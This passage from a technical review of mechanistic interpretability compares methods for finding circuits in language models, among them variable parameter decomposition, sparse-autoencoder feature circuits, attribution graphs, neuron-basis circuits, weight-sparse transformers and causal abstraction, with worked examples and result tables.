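The obvious decomposition into (3, 0) and (0, 2) needs both parts on both inputs, so its L0 is 2. The lookup table's L0 is 1, so a method that checks only the first two rows would rank it higher. VPD also checks the last two rows. An unimportant part could be left on without changing the output, but leaving on the lookup table's part for the other input changes the output from 5 to 12.

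Braun and colleagues had already described a similar case, with hypothetical networks that each specialise in one task. They also required that one could remove an unused part, partly or fully, in any combination with others. But APD did not enforce this in training and relied on gradients to estimate which parts mattered.

The requirement also applies to parts that cancel each other. If one part adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. VPD therefore has to count both as important, which makes the description longer.

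In return, descriptions of different inputs can be combined. If the network needs one set of parts on the first input and another set on the second, the two sets together should give the right output on both. In the lookup table, the two sets together give 12. The same requirement makes VPD less likely to split one mechanism into many specialised copies. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual amount, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were active at least once per million tokens.

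### The decomposition of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of them. They started with 38,912 parts. At the end, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At each token position, an average of 205 parts had an importance above zero, or 2.1% of those alive.

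The table shows how well the network predicts text with different masks. The last column is the share of its training run that the original network needed to reach the same loss.

| What stays on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
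| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the 205 parts raises the loss by 0.23 nats, or about a third of a bit, per token. The original network had already reached this higher loss about an eighth of the way through training, so the increase is about as large as the improvement from the rest of training.

Parameter decomposition shortens the description of the weights used for each token, but not the description of the whole network. A rank-one part takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the 9,972 live parts take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million for the original matrices. The 205 parts in use at one position take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, and identifying them takes about 205 × log₂ 9,972, or 2,700 bits.

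None of these figures includes the causal importance function, which has about 540 million weights based on its reported dimensions, eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. A receiver who gets the list of parts for each token does not need this function. But the list only identifies which parts of the model are necessary on that token. The rule that produces the list from the input is inside the causal importance function, a network nobody has interpreted.

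The parts can at least span several attention heads. Several heads in the model's second layer attend to recent tokens, and a circuit made of heads would list them separately. VPD describes much of this behaviour with one query part and one key part, each spread across several heads. Removing the interaction between these two parts destroyed the attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it.

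Those two parts are in use on nearly every token, which is relevant to an objection to the approach. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that the most important circuits, such as those behind deception, might be active too often for a method that relies on parts being rarely needed. One of the developers answered in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that VPD can find such parts, but would have difficulty separating many circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them. This also follows from the description length, since two parts that always occur together take fewer bits to describe as one.

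Different training runs also find different parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part to its closest counterpart from a run with another random seed, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. They think one network may have many equally good decompositions. That is possible, but the result doesn't distinguish this from a failure to find the right one.

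It is also a small model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) has since extracted circuits from the weights of models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but with a different method, which rewrites each weight matrix as a set of units with few incoming and outgoing connections.

### How much the unimportant parts matter

The weakest result comes from the adversarial test. Bushnaq and colleagues ran an adversary against the finished decomposition on 128 sequences of 512 tokens, increasing the number of steps it used to find damaging masks.

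| Steps of attack | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 40, the masked network gives almost no probability to the words the original predicts. The adversary can shrink parts only to the extent that they are unimportant according to VPD. The output therefore depends on combinations of weights that the short description leaves out.

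Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more, but they do not regard complete robustness as the goal. In theory, a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and each idle circuit then adds a little noise. This noise normally mostly cancels out, but an adversary could remove every idle circuit that pushes the output down and keep every one that pushes it up. The combined noise would then swamp the output, even though none of these circuits matters in ordinary use. A description that had to include them all would be very long.

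They have not settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition is good enough if it behaves as expected under the removals people actually want to make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology.

The argument from noise is reasonable but probably explains only part of the result. The evaluation already makes the adversary use the same r for each part across the whole batch, to stop it from exploiting noise in individual inputs. The divergence still reaches 40, which suggests flaws that affect many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues list the lack of robustness as a limitation and expect that better training could reduce it substantially.

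### Circuits made of weights

VPD's parts can serve as the nodes of a circuit, and its masks are then a stricter version of the ablation tests used in circuit discovery. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts behind this prediction and found a circuit of six parts when they simply removed the parts outside the circuit, but 150 when they used random and adversarial masks.

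| Treatment of parts outside the circuit | Probability of "her", 6 parts | Probability of "her", 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Shrunk by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Shrunk by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to understand. Four parts carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. These parts are enough to produce "her", but they cannot suppress other parts of the network that favour different words. Circuit discovery usually looks for a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour, and by that standard the six parts would be an excellent result.

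A second example checks the adversary against the original network. After "< u , v", the original model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's relevant attention-output parts reduces this to 0.015, so they clearly matter. The researchers then removed the same parts from a circuit of 158 parts. With adversarial masks on everything outside the circuit, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015. With everything outside the circuit removed instead, it stayed at about 1, which wrongly suggests that those parts have no role.

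In the forum post, the developers conclude that adversarial ablation casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. ACDC and Edge Pruning could have the same problem, because they judge a circuit by one fixed treatment of everything outside it. But the evidence comes from a few prompts on one small model, and from circuits made of VPD's parts rather than circuits those methods found.

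The sizes are not directly comparable either. A circuit found by patching has to explain only the difference between the original sentence and the altered one. VPD removes weights and needs no second sentence, so its circuit must also account for what both sentences would share, such as why a pronoun comes next at all. This alone could make the VPD circuit larger.

Adversarial masks also do not replace the completeness test of Wang and colleagues. In their example of a network with two identical paths to the answer, VPD can mark the first path as important and the second as unimportant. This description passes because the first path still gives the right answer whatever the adversary does to the second. The minimality loss also favours it because it is shorter, but the completeness test would reject it. Adversarial masks can reveal a negative head left out of a circuit, because turning it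 back on changes the output, but they can miss a backup head that matters only when another component fails.

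## How the methods feed into one another, and whether simplicity carries over

Researchers often chain these methods. An SAE or a transcoder supplies the nodes of a circuit, patching or gradients supply the edges, and a person or a language model names the nodes. Researchers usually combine the methods this way because heads and neurons mix several meanings. Yin and colleagues write that features that each have one meaning could yield sparser, cleaner graphs. But L0 counts the features in use at one point in the network, and a low L0 does not guarantee a small circuit for a whole behaviour.

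Subject–verb agreement shows how the steps fit together. After "The athlete that the managers like", a language model should prefer "does" to "do", even though "managers" is closer to the verb.

### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced this behaviour in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the running vector of every layer, and wrote each activation as h = ĥ + ε, where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is an error vector containing whatever the SAE misses. Including the error makes the equation exact, so one can patch features and errors as if they were components of the network. Each feature at each token position is a node, as is each error vector.

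The altered sentence has "athletes" instead of "athlete". The score m is the log probability of "do" minus that of "does", and a node's effect is the change in m when the node takes its value from the altered sentence. Like EAP, Marks and colleagues estimate this effect by multiplying the change in the node's value by a gradient. Suppose a feature for singular nouns has strength 4 on "athlete" and 0 on "athletes", and the gradient is −0.3. The estimate is −0.3 × (0 − 4) = 1.2, so patching this feature pushes the model towards "do". In the earliest layers a single gradient underestimates the effect, so Marks and colleagues average gradients at ten points, as in EAP-IG. They keep the nodes above a threshold and then select edges in a similar way.

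On average over four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb. About 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Removing a few feature nodes also destroyed the behaviour, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be removed to do the same. Crowdworkers rated the features as easier to interpret than the neurons.

The feature circuit is also shorter in bits, if the receiver already has the dictionaries. Identifying 100 of about 590,000 features takes about 1,900 bits, while identifying 1,500 of 9,216 neurons takes about 19,800. But the dictionaries' decoders contain about 300 million numbers, four times the model's parameter count. A different dictionary could also give a different circuit, since SAEs trained from different seeds share only some of their features.

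The node count also doesn't reflect how much each error node contains. The SAE errors account for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, and each error node is a vector of 512 numbers that nobody has interpreted. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that one can't fairly compare such a node with a neuron. When they removed the error nodes for the running vector, the circuit's performance fell sharply. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less.

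For sentences like the one about the athlete, they raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to annotate by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and two routes. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the relative clause help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. This is a plausible account of how the model avoids matching the verb to "managers", but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning that it reproduced about a fifth of the behaviour.

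### Using the names

Names are most useful when someone wants to change what a model relies on. Marks and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On balanced data, the probe's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

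They then found a circuit of 67 features for the probe's decisions. After reading the texts that activated each feature, they judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some for language associated with women. Removing these raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered accuracy on gender to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the probe afterwards raised accuracy on profession to 93.1%.

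Here the probe defined the behaviour, the SAEs supplied the nodes, attribution selected among them, and people named the selected nodes. The names were accurate enough for the researchers to choose which nodes to delete without using biographies that separated gender from profession. They could not do the same with neurons because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons.

### Attribution graphs

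In an SAE circuit, the route from one feature to another may pass through an MLP, whose nonlinear response makes the strength of the edge hard to define. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this by replacing the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

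ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

where a^{ℓ′} holds the strengths of the features at layer ℓ′.

For a single prompt, they also fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run, and add back the transcoder's errors. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, and features now affect one another linearly. The edge from feature s to feature t is

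A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of s and w_{s→t} the weight between them. The input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. If a singular-noun feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes singular verbs, the edge contributes 2. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trail stops wherever it reaches one.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain how they formed. In the athlete sentence, such a graph could show number information arriving from "athlete", but not why the attention heads attended to that word instead of "managers". Ameisen and colleagues found prompts where this omission made the graph essentially useless. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model had chosen that option.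 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. The table shows four versions of the graph for one prompt about an acronym. The second column is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

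| Nodes kept | Share of input accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

They then group related features by hand and draw a diagram of the groups. They do not measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain, because they deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

A simpler graph may be less accurate even before pruning. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each cover a single layer gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the shorter graph could not capture. If these features also reinforce one another in the original model, the shorter graph describes the wrong mechanism.

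To check for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in both the original model and the version used to build the graph. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged considerably more over further layers. Matching the original model's output on an unperturbed prompt is therefore weak evidence that the two use the same steps.

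### Pruning before naming

Naming features is expensive when a language model has to describe and test each one. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, with open tools for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, so the cost now concerns more than a few laboratories. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, reduce it by selecting features before naming them. They score feature f at token position t by

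S(f, t) = Σ_s (Δa_f(t) W_f^{(s)}) · ∇_{h_s(t)} L

where Δa_f(t) is the change in the feature's strength between the original and the altered sentence, W_f^{(s)} is the direction it writes at location s, and the gradient measures how much the task score L responds there. For each prompt they keep the K occurrences with the largest absolute scores.

Scoring features separately can miss those that matter only in combination. Chen and colleagues therefore re-rank features near the cutoff by their synergy with features already selected. The synergy of two features is the effect of restoring both minus the effects of restoring each alone. If one feature restores 0.05 of the score, another 0.20, and both together 0.40, their synergy is 0.15. In Llama-3.2-1B, this re-ranking added back a feature for tokens beginning with J, which strengthened a later feature for given names.

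On indirect object identification, 50 occurrences per prompt chosen in this way gave a KL divergence from the original output of 1.22 on Llama-3.2-1B and 0.82 on Gemma-2-2B. Without the synergy step, it took 75 occurrences to reach 1.22 and 0.81. Chen and colleagues say this reduces the work of naming features by 33%. However, the limit of 50 applies to each prompt, while a feature needs naming only once for the whole dataset, so the work falls by a third only if the number of distinct features does too.

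They also found that 100 selected occurrences did as well as about 4,000 chosen at random from the active ones. This fortyfold gap shows that most active features have little to do with the task, but not that the selected ones explain it. Faithfulness was only 0.30 on Llama and 0.34 on Gemma with 50 occurrences, and still only 0.43 and 0.55 with 200.

Keeping more features also made their descriptions less informative. The clarity measure tests whether a language model can write text that activates a feature after reading only its description. On a Python documentation task with Llama, average clarity fell from 0.765 with 50 occurrences to 0.637 with 100, although the larger set matched the model's behaviour more closely.

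### Sparse features with many connections

Lowering an SAE's L0 can make a circuit larger. Suppose every subject is singular or plural, and also a person or a thing. One dictionary has a feature for each of these four properties, and two of them are active at a time. Another has a feature for each combination, such as "plural person", and only one is active at a time. The circuit that chooses between "do" and "does" needs only whether the subject is singular or plural, so it must include twice as many features with the second dictionary.

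| Dictionary | L0 | Edges to the verb on one sentence | Edges to the verb over all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate properties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Combinations | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With ten two-way properties, the first dictionary would have an L0 of 10 and still need two edges, while the second would have an L0 of 1 and need 1,024. A graph for one prompt would not show this difference, because only one of the 1,024 edges is in use at a time.

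Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features became less general as the transcoder grew. The circuit for a task can therefore be large even when the graph for each prompt is small. This adds to the dependence on wording that already affects circuits of attention heads.

### Neurons as nodes

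The case for using features as nodes also rests on how badly neurons do, which depends on what counts as a neuron. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of the final output as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the numbers just before the second matrix. The nonlinear function acts on these coordinates one at a time, which makes it useful for the network to store meaningful quantities in them, before the second matrix mixes them.

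Arora and colleagues used the same four kinds of agreement sentence, but with Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs for that model. For each kind, they ranked nodes on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k, set all other nodes to their average values, and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs. Circuits of the inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, which closed much, but not all, of the gap to SAE features.

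The rest of the gap came from the ranking method. The averaged gradients that Marks and colleagues used can be noisy in deep models, so Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. RelP treats nonlinear steps as linear when it computes gradients. For a function of the form x · σ(x), for instance, it holds σ(x) at its current value and lets only the first x vary. With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and removing them nearly eliminated the behaviour. These circuits were as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, and they required no error nodes or dictionary training.

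RelP only chooses the nodes, and the faithfulness test uses the original model, so the result doesn't depend on the linear approximation being accurate. The result is good evidence that much of the features' earlier advantage came from a poor choice of neurons and a weaker ranking. Arora and colleagues reached similar conclusions with two Gemma models.

However, a circuit with few neurons can still need many edges. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and selected connections between them, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They also concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as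 "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the strength of five of the six altered the model's top answer.

Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. But they selected neurons by activation strength, not by effect on the output, so their comparison does not test the method that worked for Arora and colleagues.

### Simpler activations and larger or smaller circuits

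A more direct test is to make a network's activations simpler and see whether its circuits shrink. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, did this with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. Starting from the same GPT-2 small checkpoint, Elimadi trained several models on the same billion tokens. The standard model minimised the usual loss. The others minimised

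(1 − α) L_clean + α L_adv

where L_adv is the loss after a ten-step attack on the token embeddings. In the main comparison α was 0.5, and the attack could shift each embedding by up to a tenth of the average embedding length. Both models still chose the right name in over 99% of indirect object sentences, so differences in circuit size were not due to one model being worse at the task.

Elimadi then trained matching SAEs, each with 12,288 features and an average L0 of 32, on the vector entering block 8 of each model. The adversarially trained model looked simpler on three measures. Its squared reconstruction error was 2.65% lower, it had 26% fewer features active at the relevant positions (1,196 rather than 1,612), and it needed 276 features rather than 343 to account for 90% of the total attribution.

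To find circuits, Elimadi used EAP-IG to rank all 32,491 edges between the original heads and MLPs, then tested circuits at a fixed series of sizes. The table shows the first size that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard model | Edges, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
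| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model with simpler activations had a smaller circuit at 90% and 95%, but not at 85%. At 70% the standard model's circuit was smaller, although Elimadi does not count circuits below 85% as faithful. The series jumps from 512 to 1,000 edges, so tied circuits may differ by a few hundred edges.

The faithfulness scores behind these counts make the gaps look less dramatic:

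| Edges kept | Faithfulness, standard model | Faithfulness, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At 1,000 edges the two models' faithfulness differs by only 0.04, but only the adversarially trained model is above 0.90. The standard model's faithfulness then rises so slowly that it needs 4,000 edges to reach 0.90. The eightfold gap at 95% depends on counting the first time a circuit reaches the target. The adversarially trained model passes 0.95 at 2,000 edges, drops below it at 4,000 and passes it again at 8,000. If faithfulness had to stay above 0.95 as the circuit grew, the standard model would need 16,000 edges and the adversarially trained model 8,000. The adversarially trained model still does better at every size shown from 1,000 edges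 up, so the direction of the result is more certain than the size of the gap.

The pattern also held in other training runs. Four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks each needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%. In a second pair, trained on a different text collection, one model needed 4,000 edges at 90% and 8,000 at 95%, while the other needed 1,000 and 2,000.

These results come from one small base model and mainly one task. The adversarially trained model was noticeably worse at the greater-than task, so it could have fewer active features because it performs the task less well. The SAEs also cover a single layer, while the circuits run through the whole network. And adversarial training could have simplified the activations and the circuits independently. The experiment does show that the number of SAE features active on a task is not a reliable measure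 of circuit size, because which of the two models has the smaller circuit depends on the level of faithfulness.

### Sparsity from the start

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the connections themselves by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. In one task, which resembles verb agreement, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

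For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss, removing nodes by fixing them at their average values. A node was a single neuron or channel, and an edge was a single nonzero weight. At any task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with similar overall performance. Removing the circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

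Part of the difference comes from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. Ten nodes feeding ten others have 100 edges in a dense model, but only 10 if one weight in ten is nonzero. Still, the sparse circuits have to perform the task with those few connections, and some are small enough to follow completely. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second.

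Researchers also used a circuit for nested lists to predict a failure. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This result supports the explanation better than the edge count does, because the researchers derived the failure from the mechanism before testing it.

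Making the weights sparser also made the running vector's activations sparser, without a separate penalty on that vector, so simplicity carried over between levels here. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have interpretable roles on their own, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But Wu and colleagues found that these gains did not reliably extend to different wordings of a task.

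A model's description length also includes the positions of its nonzero weights. Specifying these takes roughly L0 log N bits, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights and N is the number of possible weights. Gao and colleagues found that increasing N while keeping L0 fixed improved the model's performance and made its circuits smaller. The wider model therefore had smaller circuits despite its longer description.

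Sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training and running a dense model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect it to produce frontier models. They instead trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. The experiment shows that a direction from the sparse model can control the dense one, but not that the dense model uses an equally small circuit.

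## Causal abstraction as a common framework, and its need for a limit on complexity

Description length is one candidate for a common account of these methods. The main alternative is causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple algorithm and the network respond in the same way when a researcher changes matching parts of both, without considering length. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose this framework as the foundation of mechanistic interpretability and restate about a dozen existing methods in its terms.

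### Matching an algorithm to a network

A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. An algorithm is a causal model with a few variables, and a network is one with a great many. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables, along with a function that translates the group's values into the algorithm's. The groups cannot overlap, and some network variables may belong to none. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if

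τ(N after intervention i) = A after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that the alignment covers. Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. Changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which applies the patching used in circuit discovery to the network and the algorithm together. For example, an algorithm can add a, b and c by computing s = a + b and then s + c. On a base input of (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the output is 6. On a source input of (4, 5, 7), s is 9. Putting the source's s into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. If a network adds in this way, copying some part of its internal state from the source run into the base run should change its output from 6 to 12.

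Suppose the network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = s + 2c and h₂ = 2s − c, and outputs 0.6h₁ + 0.2h₂, which equals s + c. Neither neuron represents s alone, but (h₁ + 2h₂)/5 equals s and (2h₁ − h₂)/5 equals c, so one can change s without changing c.

| Taken from the source run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| First neuron | 23 | 3 | 14.4 |
| Second neuron | 9 | 11 | 7.6 |
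| s | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Only the last swap gives the 12 that the algorithm predicts. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the model's output matches the algorithm's, which is called the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The test can also reject an algorithm that always gets the right answer. Computing t = b + c first and then adding a gives the same sums. With t taken from the source, this algorithm predicts 1 + 12 = 13. But the inputs (4, 5, 7) and (5, 4, 7) produce the same hidden neuron values, although t is 12 for the first and 11 for the second. Any swap at this layer therefore has the same effect whichever of the two is the source, so it cannot match the algorithm for both.

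### Where each method fits

A circuit selects parts of the network. Geiger and colleagues describe it as an abstraction with three variables, for the input, the output, and whether the connections outside the circuit are cut. The abstraction holds if the network still shows the behaviour when those connections are cut. It has no variables for the steps inside the circuit, so it cannot explain how the circuit works. Explaining that requires an algorithm, such as the one for adding a, b and c.

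An SAE describes activations in a new set of coordinates, its features. Geiger and colleagues treat this change of coordinates as an invertible translation between neurons and features, which is exact only if the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. Real SAEs don't, so the translation is approximate, and researchers still have to match the features to the variables of an algorithm.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, starts from the algorithm instead. It uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activation such that swapping chosen coordinates produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the advance as searching over linear subspaces instead of sets of neurons. In the example above, DAS should find the direction for s, which a search over single neurons would miss. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that DAS and SAEs share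 an assumption, since both produce linear features.

Training a probe involves choosing a variable and a place in the model to look for it. The weights of a linear probe define directions in activation space, and researchers can swap the activations' values along those directions between runs to test the variable's effect on the model. Training the probe doesn't involve such a swap, so the probe alone doesn't test that effect.

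Geiger and colleagues do not include parameter decomposition among the methods they restate. Parameter decomposition changes the rules for computing variables rather than the variables' values, but their general definition of an intervention allows both kinds of change.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, offer a related framework based on causal mediation. A mediator is anything that lies on the causal path from input to output. Its importance is its indirect effect on some output measure m:

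IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here z₁ is the mediator's normal value on input x, and z₂ is the value the researcher gives it. In the adding network, the indirect effect of s is 6 − 12 = −6, while that of the first neuron is 6 − 14.4 = −8.4. The neuron has the larger effect although it matches no variable of the algorithm. Mediation measures how much a unit affects the output, while causal abstraction also requires that effect to match the algorithm's prediction.

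Mueller and colleagues sort methods by the units on which they intervene:

| Unit | How researchers find candidates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, or the output of an MLP or attention block | Already in the network | Coarse |
| Attention head | Already in the network | May do several jobs |
| Neuron or group of neurons | Already in the network | Mixed meanings, and 2ⁿ possible groups of n neurons |
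| Direction or subspace across neurons | With an added model, such as a probe or an SAE | The added model may introduce its own errors |

Mueller and colleagues class circuit discovery and alignment search as causal, and SAEs as correlational because their training involves no intervention. This distinction helps explain why a feature list and a circuit are different kinds of result. They also recommend looking beyond the mostly linear mediators in current use, but causal abstraction has problems with non-linear mediators.

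### Matching any network to any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require an explanation to be short. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a valid, if not very useful, interpretation of itself. The definition also does not require the map between network and algorithm to be simple. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave out such a requirement because they worry that allowing only linear maps could rule out meaningful structure.

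Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it. They consider interchange interventions, including ones whose swapped values come from earlier swaps, and they make five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs, as one can with all finite strings of text.
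- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The adding network above violates the second assumption, which is why an algorithm could be rejected for it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy this assumption if one ignores rounding, and they argue that trained models come close to satisfying it.

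A different network, which adds three single digits, shows how the proof works. Its hidden layer has two numbers. The first joins the input digits, so (1, 2, 3) becomes 123, and the second is always 0. Later layers add the digits of the first number and ignore the second. We can match this network to the algorithm that first computes t = b + c by using a map that translates the hidden state (123, 0) into t = 5 and a remainder of 123.

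Take t = 12 from the source input (4, 5, 7). The algorithm predicts 1 + 12 = 13. No real input has t = 12 with a remainder of 123, so the map can send this pair to any unused hidden state. If it sends the pair to (409, 1), the network outputs 4 + 0 + 9 = 13, as predicted. The same construction works for every pair of inputs and for any other correct algorithm, and it doesn't require knowing the order in which the later layers add the digits. The second assumption makes it possible for the map to identify the input, and the third guarantees a hidden state with the required output.

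### The experiments with stronger maps

Proving that a map exists does not show that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of three strengths. The weakest worked with individual neurons, the next was a rotation as in DAS, and the strongest was a reversible neural network.

The first task was to compute (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), which is true when both pairs of vectors are equal or both are unequal. A small MLP with three hidden layers learned this almost perfectly. Where the network appeared to represent the two equalities depended on the map. With linear maps, IIA for the obvious algorithm, which first checks each pair, was much lower at the third layer than earlier on, which suggested that the early layers represent the equalities. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. The strongest maps also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

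For one algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes everything else in one step, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. According to the theorem, a perfect map should exist if the assumptions hold. The reversible network could fit 1,000 training examples with an IIA above 99%, but not the full set of 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity for the map in the proof. The maps used in practice are therefore less powerful than those the theorem allows.

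The second task was indirect object identification in Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with all of them to some degree. With random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. They also followed the largest model through training, in which it began to do the task at around step 3,000:

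| Map | IIA with Pythia-410M |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, and is close to perfect only at the end |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, except for a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |

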